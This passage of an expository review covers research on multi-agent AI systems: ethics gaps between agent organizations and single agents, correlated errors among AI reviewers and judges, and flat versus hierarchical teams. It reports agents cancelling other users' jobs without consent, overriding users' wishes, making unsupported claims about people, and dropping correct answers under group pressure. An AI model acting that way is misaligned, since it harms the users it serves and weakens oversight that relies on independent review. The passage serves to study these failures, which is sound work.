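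The experiment spread 90 organizations over four structures and several other features, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that dividing the work at all matters more than how the agents are connected, which is a narrower claim than "architecture determines conduct". The programming results are consistent with this, since single agents scored about 0.95 on ethics and teams of two, four or eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85.

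The choice of model had a much larger effect. The table shows the organization's score minus the single agent's, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

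Opus 4.5 came out three months after Opus 4.1, and Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had given it extra training to behave safely as an agent. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between organizations and single agents on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news task, it improved both about equally, so the gap remained. Even on consulting, a few organizations running Opus 4.5 produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

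Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organization. GPT-5-mini did better for the client when it worked alone, because agents in its organizations often failed to send emails or format them correctly. The claim in the summary's title that organizations "can be" less aligned fits these results better than the "are" in the paper's title.

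Newer models do not always have a smaller gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of five Claude models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. The original paper lists among its contributions that review-based remedies do not close the gap, but it reports no experiments on them. The follow-up tested several of these remedies and found them unreliable, but appointing a safety lead and writing down the safety requirements usually worked.

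### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the tasks force agents to choose between two goals, so the choice should not count against them. The programming tasks do set impossible targets. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, treating a patient for sepsis costs \$4,000, discharging one costs \$500, and the average cost per patient should not exceed \$1,000. That budget allows treatment for 14 patients in 100, but 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, so even a perfect diagnostician who kept to the budget would leave half of them untreated. In the news task, the test articles contain too much misinformation for a full list of 50 to meet the 5% limit, and no list could reach the target for views either.

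Shen and colleagues reply that the consulting tasks reproduce temptations that companies have repeatedly found profitable enough to act on. Comparing single agents with organizations also doesn't require attainable targets, because both faced the same conflict. But the results are weak evidence about ordinary work, where doing the job well and behaving well usually go together.

The conflict also affects what a low ethics score means. In the sepsis task, single agents running Opus 4.5 mostly wrote simple prompts that led the program to treat every patient. Such a program earns a perfect ethics score because it misses no cases, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat. Organizations more often wrote programs that treated patients selectively, at lower cost and with ethics scores of 0.8 to 0.97. A hospital might reasonably prefer some of those programs.

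A language model may also judge ethics unreliably, for instance by rewarding a proposal for cautious wording. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores of seven models from different providers, and got similar results when they reworded the instructions. They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals, without telling them which system had written each one or how the models had scored it. They told these raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, whatever its tone.

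| Average ethics rating (0 to 1) | Single agent | Organization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| People | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The gap in human ratings was about four-fifths as large and barely changed without the refusals (0.70 against 0.38). Human and model ratings agreed only moderately on individual proposals, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each proposal had one human rater, drawn from an online panel, so it is unknown how closely two human raters would have agreed. The check is good evidence that organizations did worse on average, but weaker evidence about any particular proposal.

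The most philosophical objection is that "ethics" here means following one developer's specification. The human check doesn't fully answer this, because the raters used a checklist adapted from the same principles. Shen and colleagues say they measure adherence to a specification, and they call for work on other notions of misalignment. Their main question, though, is whether Anthropic's training of Claude to follow these principles still works when several copies of Claude share a job. The specification is a sensible standard for that question, but it is less suited to comparing Claude with OpenAI's models, which had different training.

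### One agent for each user

In all of these tasks, the agents work for one client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people and have to share something. Researchers' agents share a computing budget, programmers' agents compete to get fixes into a release, patients' agents book appointments at a full clinic, and personal assistants arrange a group order or trip. In 77 scenarios, the paper compares one coordinator that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It uses records of the agents' actions to score how well the group does, and does not grade ethics. The models are also newer, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

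The coordinator did better in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could message each other, and 7% as a team without messages. The gap was smaller in the release setting, where the coordinator achieved 92% and the team 81%. In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as teams did.

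Some agents treated other users badly. When they shared a computing budget, agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so here too a better result could come with worse behaviour. In 65% to 77% of the personal assistant runs, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode the requesting user's wishes. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, an agent made an unsupported claim about a person. A Claude model judged whether there was consent and whether claims were supported, and nobody compared its judgments with those of people.

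Other agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed when a patient's information arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts. Direct messages didn't reliably help. Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded in 81.0% of cases without them and 69.5% with them, although agents in both setups could read shared patient notes.

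Much of the coordinator's advantage probably comes from having every user's request in one place, which fits the case for fewer agents. With the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

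Clearer instructions did even more at the clinic. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions. A coordinator with the same instructions would be a fairer comparison, but the result shows that separate agents can serve a group well when each is told what the group needs.

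## Do different agents make different mistakes?

Gates and votes both work only if some reviewers correctly judge cases that others get wrong. Most of the calculations so far assumed that errors are independent, meaning that one reviewer's mistake on a project doesn't make the next reviewer more likely to misjudge it.

There are good reasons to doubt that different agents make different mistakes. Copies of one model had identical training, models from different companies learned from much of the same text, and all the reviewers of a project may read the same ambiguous request or misleading source.

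### A shared cause of error

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai add shared causes of error to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Suppose each reviewer forms an impression of how faulty a project looks, and approves it if the impression is mild enough. Part of this impression is common to all the reviewers, perhaps because the project contains a plausible false claim. The rest is particular to each reviewer. Reviewer $i$'s impression is

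$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $W$ is the shared part and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reviewer's own. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reviewer approves if $Z_i \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that such a draw falls below $x$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. This cutoff makes the probability of approval equal to $p$, which is $p_G$ for good projects and $p_B$ for bad ones.

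$\rho$ is the latent error correlation. When it is 0, the reviewers err independently, and as it approaches 1, they all vote the same way. It can differ between good and bad projects.

A simpler example shows why correlated errors make reviewers in series less effective. Suppose each reviewer approves 25% of bad projects on average, but approves 45% of the half that look plausible and only 5% of the rest. Three reviewers in series then approve $(0.45^3+0.05^3)/2$, or 4.6%, of bad projects. That is nearly three times the 1.6% they would approve if every bad project were equally easy to spot. Similarly, when reviewers tend to reject the same good projects, a polyarchy approves fewer of them.

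The next table applies Li and Hai's model to the reviewers in the running example, with a latent correlation of 0.6 for both good and bad projects.

| Arrangement | Good accepted, independent | Good accepted, correlated | Bad accepted, independent | Bad accepted, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Approval hierarchy of three | 51% | 63% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 83% | 16% | 22% |
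| Polyarchy of three | 99% | 94% | 58% | 44% |

When reviewers' mistakes are correlated, any arrangement of reviewers behaves more like a single reviewer. This can help a chain that is too strict. If half of the projects are good and a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, three correlated gates earn slightly more per project than three independent ones (0.272 against 0.248). But designers mostly add gates because a bad project would lose a lot. If it loses ten times what a good one gains, three independent gates earn 0.18 per project and three correlated ones lose 0.14.

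### Why a larger majority stops helping

As a committee grows, its members' individual errors cancel but the shared part of their impressions does not. An infinitely large majority therefore errs whenever $W$ alone is enough to push the typical reviewer to the wrong side of the cutoff. If each reviewer is right with probability $p$, above one half, this happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

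With 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.6, the majority of an unlimited number of reviewers is wrong 13.9% of the time. The majority of three independent reviewers with the same accuracy is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Li and Hai also prove that no other way of combining the votes can reduce the error to zero if errors are correlated on both good and bad projects.

This floor comes from cases misleading enough to make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. Li and Hai's model always includes some of these cases, because a normal variable can take any value. Correlation alone does not create the floor. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if every voter remains more likely to be right than wrong on every case, the accuracy of a majority vote still approaches certainty as the group grows, only more slowly.

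Researchers often summarize correlation as an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of $r$, their combined vote varies about as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent judges. Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation between errors, which is lower than the latent one. For the reviewers in the table, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.38, so the effective number can never exceed $1/0.38$, or 2.6, no matter how many judges vote.

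An evaluation can easily overstate its evidence if it treats judges' votes as independent when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges compare pairs of responses, then tested whether one set of responses was significantly better than another. In up to 28% of their samples, the difference was significant only if they counted every vote as separate evidence. They caution that the effective number of independent votes does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

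### How often models err together

Li and Hai measured correlation in 174,384 votes by 28 models. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and eight were commercial, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models approved or rejected four kinds of items: claims paired with a piece of evidence, worked solutions to mathematical problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers knew the right verdict in every case. For example, they had planted an arithmetic mistake in half of the solutions and bugs in 157 of the 357 programs.

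Taking the majority of three votes from the same model barely reduced errors. Each model voted three times on every item at a setting that makes its output partly random, and the median latent correlation between these votes was 1.00. Between open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages exclude models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because their votes vary too little to estimate a correlation.

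Larger committees helped much less than they would have if their members' errors were independent. Going from 3 members to 25 reduced the average loss by 21% in fact verification, 13% in code review and 11% in truthfulness. In mathematics, where many of the smaller models judged hardly better than chance, the same increase raised the loss by 3%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar figure on different tasks. Nine models from seven families made judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, their errors had an ordinary correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At their error rates, this corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would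 have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Shared difficulty explained only about 7% to 14% of the main dataset's shortfall from independence, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items. The correct answer in these tests was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the shared errors may reflect a shared reading of the sentences that differs from the annotators'. Kohli also chose the best member after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its performance.

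Models also make similar errors when they produce numbers instead of verdicts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is loose because the humans answered different questions, and a surprising event makes everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction.

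Errors overlap less on some tasks. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on optimization problems. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.50 on a version of the travelling salesman problem, but from −0.45 to −0.20 on a molecular task, where one model tended to do well when another did badly.

### The same wrong answer

When models vote on an answer, their errors do less damage if they are spread across different wrong options, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked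 the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Voting may work better on open-ended problems than on yes-or-no questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when there are many ways to go wrong, the correct answer can be the most common one even if fewer than half of the agents find it. If 40% of agents are right and the rest divide evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer leads each wrong one by 30 percentage points. The results from yes-or-no benchmarks may therefore understate how well voting works on problems such as calculations with numerical answers. They apply more directly to reviewers, who usually have to say yes or no.

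### Whether more capable models err more alike

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern on two leaderboards and in a test of screening job applicants, even after accounting for which company made each model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more capable models' mistakes were more alike, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

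The trend toward more correlated errors among more accurate models seems to continue in newer models. Hossain and colleagues tested models as judges that picked the better of two responses. Five open-weight models had an average accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of 0.20, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92% and an error correlation of 0.56. On the latent scale, these correlations are roughly 0.3 and 0.85. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 93.3% of the time, only slightly above their 92% average. Three judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached 98%.

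Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as judges improve. If three judges each erred independently on 5% of the pairs, and 3% of the labels were wrong, their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. That isn't enough to explain 0.56, but the cases that all the frontier judges get wrong are worth rechecking. For weaker models the problem is probably minor. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made strongly correlated errors when estimating quantities, and removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answers made little difference.

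In programming, by contrast, one study found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and checked which tests each program failed. On a scale where 0 means independence, the least similar pair scored 0.80 and one pair of weak models scored 2.40. The researchers attribute this to weak models making the same simple errors, while stronger ones avoid these and fail in more distinctive ways. All 12 models are well behind the current frontier, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

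These results can both be true. The multiple-choice questions that a strong model still gets wrong probably include those with the most attractive wrong options, which attract other strong models too. A program can fail in many more ways. A team that uses two strong models from different companies should therefore measure how often both miss the same cases in its own work, rather than assume either result.

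### What makes errors overlap less

Giving copies of one model different personas is probably the easiest way to diversify a team, but it does very little to make their mistakes differ. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) tested agents on medical cases and found that different personas reduced the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.69 to 0.65. Different randomness settings had even less effect.

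A role that changes an agent's task can do more to make its errors differ from those of other agents. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an advocate and a domain expert checked whether claims matched the evidence, and their errors correlated at between 0.67 and 0.93 on all six datasets. A sceptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.29 on one dataset but at 0.98 on another, so a designer can't assume that a sceptic will make different errors without checking.

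Using several models helps more reliably, but their errors are still far from independent. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, majority votes among programs written by different models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. Votes among programs written by a single model achieved 24% to 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Using models from different companies does not reliably make their errors more different. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers were almost as correlated with each other (0.42) as three versions of Gemini were (0.40). After accounting for capability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026)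 replaced the auditor in a fact-checking system with one from another family. This did not make the system's verdicts more accurate, or more independent of the verdicts of a single judge that read the same evidence.

Combining strong and weak models lowers correlation much more. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a frontier judge and an open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker judges erred more often, and the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best judges were without them. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges averaged only 68%, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Weak judges are worth adding when the strong ones are not much better, and a designer who doesn't know how much better they are should weight the votes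 by measured accuracy.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) varied the model, the agent software around it and the programming language at once. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program for a missile-defence problem and found that many of the programs failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues took 48 agent-written programs that had passed an initial check and ran each on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake: they drew the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller. In other places the specification itself was ambiguous.

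Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three, and raised the share with no failures from 56% to 68%. The fall in the average overstates the benefit, because a single program accounted for more than half of all the failures and two sound programs can outvote it. Voting protected well against an unusually bad program, but not against mistakes that the programs shared.

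Extra reasoning has had mixed effects. Li and Hai collected their main votes as one-word verdicts with reasoning switched off, although a careful reviewer would normally be allowed to reason. When they let the models reason first, latent correlation on bad cases among the open-weight models fell by 0.19 in fact verification and 0.11 in truthfulness. They found no clear change among the frontier models, but had too few usable pairs to rule out a moderate one. For one model sampled repeatedly on fact verification, the correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.80, so repeated votes by a reasoning model may be somewhat more useful than the main results suggest.

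Even presenting the same evidence differently can help a little. Pavlíček and colleagues asked one model to judge 300 claims five times each, shuffling the passages of evidence between readings. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading.

### How many approvals to require

Correlation also affects which voting rule is best. With three independent reviewers from the running example, requiring two out of three votes is best when the gain from a good project is between 0.37 and 4.4 times the loss from a bad one. At a latent correlation of 0.6, this range shrinks to between 0.67 and 2.0, because a two-to-one split is weaker evidence when the two who agree may share a mistake. A designer therefore needs a more precise estimate of the ratio of gain to loss to know whether majority voting is the best rule.

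Li and Hai tested how much a designer gains by choosing the threshold deliberately. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations, and chose how many approvals each committee should require based on those estimates. They then measured the results on the other half. Their measure of loss is 100 times the sum of the share of good cases rejected and the share of bad cases accepted, with the second share multiplied by a weight between a quarter and four.

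| How the committee's threshold was set | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, with measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking the costs and each member's error rates into account produced 82% of the improvement. Modelling correlation produced the other 18%, a small gain but distinguishable from zero. The two cost-based methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so the difference between those thresholds must often have made little difference to the loss. Correlation mattered more for predicting how well a committee would do. Predictions that included it explained 97% of the variation in loss, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

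A designer with limited time should therefore work out the costs first. Estimating correlations also requires many cases with known answers, and the estimates are still rough. In about 77% of Li and Hai's calculations, the pairwise correlations were mathematically inconsistent with each other and needed adjusting.

The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used for estimation, whereas real work changes over time. A threshold chosen on last year's invoices may not suit this year's. The models also voted without seeing each other's verdicts. Agents that discuss a case first may conform to one another, which would make correlations measured beforehand too low.

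### When unanimous approval is a warning

Li and Hai show that nine approvals out of nine may not be better evidence that a project is good than eight out of nine, if errors are more strongly correlated on bad projects than on good ones.

In an exaggerated example, nine reviewers each independently approve 75% of good projects. One bad project in ten has a fault that none of them can see, so they all approve it. Each reviewer independently approves one in six of the other bad projects. Approval is unanimous for 7.5% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, so if the two kinds are equally common, a unanimously approved project is more likely to be bad than good. Exactly eight reviewers approve 22.5% of good projects but fewer than one in 100,000 bad ones. A single dissent is reassuring here because it indicates that the project does not have the invisible fault.

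In Li and Hai's own nine-member example, the effect is milder, and unanimous approval is only weaker evidence of quality than eight approvals. This reversal is probably uncommon, because the average correlations they measured on good and bad cases were almost equal. But some pairs of models were more correlated on bad cases, especially in fact verification and truthfulness.

Unanimous answers are usually more accurate, but how much more depends on the task. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall and the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics, but only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time on two benchmarks that depend more on scientific and general knowledge. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found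 that between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong on three sets of medical questions, and 79% were wrong on a set written to challenge experts.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that users can't tell these cases apart by looking at the votes. A long record of votes is more informative. If 20 advisers were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, at least two would dissent on about 61% of questions. If a panel splits much less often than its members' accuracy implies, either the questions are easy or its members make the same mistakes, and someone should check some of its unanimous answers by hand.

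New evidence can also expose a shared mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* searched for material that contradicted each unanimous answer, then asked the question again with that material in the prompt. Wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, and correct ones only 3% to 6%. A changed answer was therefore a useful warning of error, but most wrong answers did not change.

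## Can a reviewer tell good work from bad?

Even a reviewer who errs independently of everyone else helps only as far as $p_G$ exceeds $p_B$. When rejected work goes back for revision, the reviewer can also do harm, because the worker may spoil something that was already right. Suppose that a share $g$ of drafts is good and the worker revises each rejected draft once. Revision repairs a bad draft with probability $f$ and spoils a good one with probability $s$. Review then raises the share of good work if

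$$(1-g)(1-p_B)\,f > g\,(1-p_G)\,s.$$

With the usual reviewer, if half of the drafts are good, this holds as long as $f$ is at least 0.27 times $s$. If 90% of the drafts are good, $f$ has to be at least 2.4 times $s$. A fairly skilled reviewer can therefore make the work worse if most of the drafts were already good.

### A manager who can demand revisions

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested what happens when a manager gains the power to demand revisions. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote business reports on gaming laptops using product specifications and customer reviews. The manager could only comment in the flat teams, while in the hierarchical teams it could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. Prompts, tools and data were otherwise the same,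 and for each laptop the same models filled the same roles in both teams. Both kinds of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, 86 in all. A panel of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every report from 1 to 5.

| Average per report | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
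| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams did better on utility ($d = 0.42$, $p = 0.009$) and on clarity ($d = 0.34$, $p = 0.030$), where $d$ is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens and 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

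The hierarchical writers added the extra hedging during revision. Their first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat teams' reports in hedging, vocabulary and length, though this comparison did not cover quality. After a first revision, drafts had about two more hedges per 1,000 words and were 38 words longer. The median revision kept 88% of the previous text, so the writers were mostly softening and qualifying claims rather than rethinking the analysis.

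Each revision the manager ordered was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. This could partly be because managers sent back the weaker drafts. The drop also halves if we exclude the three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision. In the 11 runs where the manager never ordered a revision, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

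### How much the laptop reports can show

These effects are small. Both gaps are about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and 53% more hedging adds fewer than two words to a report of about 1,040 words. With 43 pairs, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.44, which is larger than either effect it found. Statistically significant effects from studies with this little power tend to be overestimates.

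The judges are another weakness, because they are the same five models that wrote the reports. They agreed poorly on scores, although all five favored the flat teams on utility and four did on clarity. Two people also compared the reports for 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written each one. They chose the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 comparisons that weren't ties, which is hardly better than chance. One preferred the flat report in 14 of 20 cases and the other in only 7 of 19. Some of the added hedging may also have been justified, because each laptop had only about ten customer reviews.

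A manager also had hardly any factual mistakes to find. In 85 of the 86 reports, every specification from the product listing was correct. Both teams already had a critic with a tool for checking claims against the data, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a manager's veto to that critic, not the effect of having any review at all.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that this kind of authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and lowers it when the manager can only give opinions. Their experiment modestly supports the second claim. It can't test the first, because the reports had almost no factual errors for a manager to catch.

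### Why comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams disagree

Support for the first claim has to come from other studies, which conflict. According to Agachan and colleagues, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) found that flat teams beat hierarchical ones on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) mostly found the opposite in *OrgAgent*. In their company-like hierarchy, three executive agents plan the work, a drafter writes an answer with help from a reviewer or specialist if the plan calls for one, and two more agents produce the final version and check its format. In the flat version, seven of these agents work as peers.

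| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
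| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |

MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about a passage that sometimes doesn't contain the answer, and MuSR questions are about long stories such as murder mysteries.

The largest gains are on SQuAD 2.0, and many of them probably come from declining to answer. On the unanswerable questions, single agents never declined with any of three models, flat teams declined at most 3% of the time, and hierarchies declined 19% to 37% of the time. A reviewer can fairly easily catch an answer to an unanswerable question by looking for it in the passage. But the single agents may never have declined because their instructions didn't make clear that they could. A better prompt might close part of the gap without adding agents.

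Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchies do better where answers are easy to verify and flat teams do better on open-ended or social tasks. The MuSR results don't fit this well. MuSR's questions have definite answers, yet the flat teams did better with two of the three models. The researchers can score answers against a key, but the reviewing agent doesn't have one. To check who committed the murder in a story, it has to work through the story again, which is about as hard as solving it. A better predictor of when hierarchies help may be how much easier it is for the reviewer to check an answer than to produce one.

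"Hierarchy" also means different things in the two studies. Wang and colleagues limit who takes part at each stage, and their hierarchies used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than their flat teams. The laptop teams already worked in a fixed order, and the manager's authority only added revisions. An orderly process could beat an open discussion among seven agents even if giving a manager a veto does harm.

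### Giving up a correct answer

In a flat team, the members review one another, and an agent that has the right answer may drop it because the others disagree. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured this with 12 open-weight models. Each model saw a question and the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason first. One small model switched 40.8% of the time, and without it the 13.3% average would be about 10.8%.

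Even meaningless group labels affected conformity. It rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the model in the same group as the seven others, and fell to 7.6% when it placed the others in a different group. Adding one participant with the correct answer didn't help when that participant belonged to the same group as the majority. When the model's own group was wrong and the only correct answer came from outside it, conformity rose further, to 21.4%. Reasoning removed most of these effects. Where agents can't reason before they vote, a simple precaution is to hide who wrote each answer.

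The laptop experiment offers limited evidence about pressure from a superior. Writers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, yet they returned only one of 34 drafts unchanged. This result shows that writers comply, but it doesn't show how often an order makes an agent give up something correct.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups gained when members moved toward an answer better than their own. It also found that following a worse majority could quickly erase the group's best answer, especially when the members were language models. Following the majority is still often sensible, since a majority is usually better informed than one member.

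### When debate helps

Discussion improves accuracy only if something pulls the agents toward the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theoretical results from 2025. Choi and colleagues assume that each agent's belief equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs, and show that its expected confidence in the right answer stays the same between rounds. Debate can make such agents' beliefs more similar without making them more accurate. Hu and colleagues assume that agents treat one another's answers as evidence about an underlying concept, and prove that under some further conditions debate beats the initial majority vote.

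*When Debate Helps* (2026) locates the possible gain from debate in cases where some agent proposes the right answer but a majority vote picks a wrong one. For debate to correct the error, whoever makes the final choice must, like a reviewer, be able to recognise the right answer without counting how many agents gave it.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model how a correct minority can win. Suppose that nearly everyone in a team is wrong. An agent with the right answer withholds it and repeats the majority's answer with probability $c$, and then comes to believe that answer with probability $a$. If the agent speaks up instead, its dissent makes others reconsider, and $\gamma$ is the net rate at which reconsidering moves agents to the right answer. The correct minority grows if $(1-c)\gamma > ca$, which is the same as

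$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.5, the minority can win as long as agents withhold dissent less than 55% of the time. If agents who reconsider are as likely to end up wrong as right, $\gamma$ is zero and speaking up doesn't help.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model by splitting the clues to each problem among several agents and comparing what the agents told the group with what they answered in private. Across nine language models, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding exceeded the threshold. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on MuSiQue, where $\gamma$ was always negative. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Making every agent conform nearly eliminated the gain, but making every agent speak up increased it in only one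 of the four models tested.

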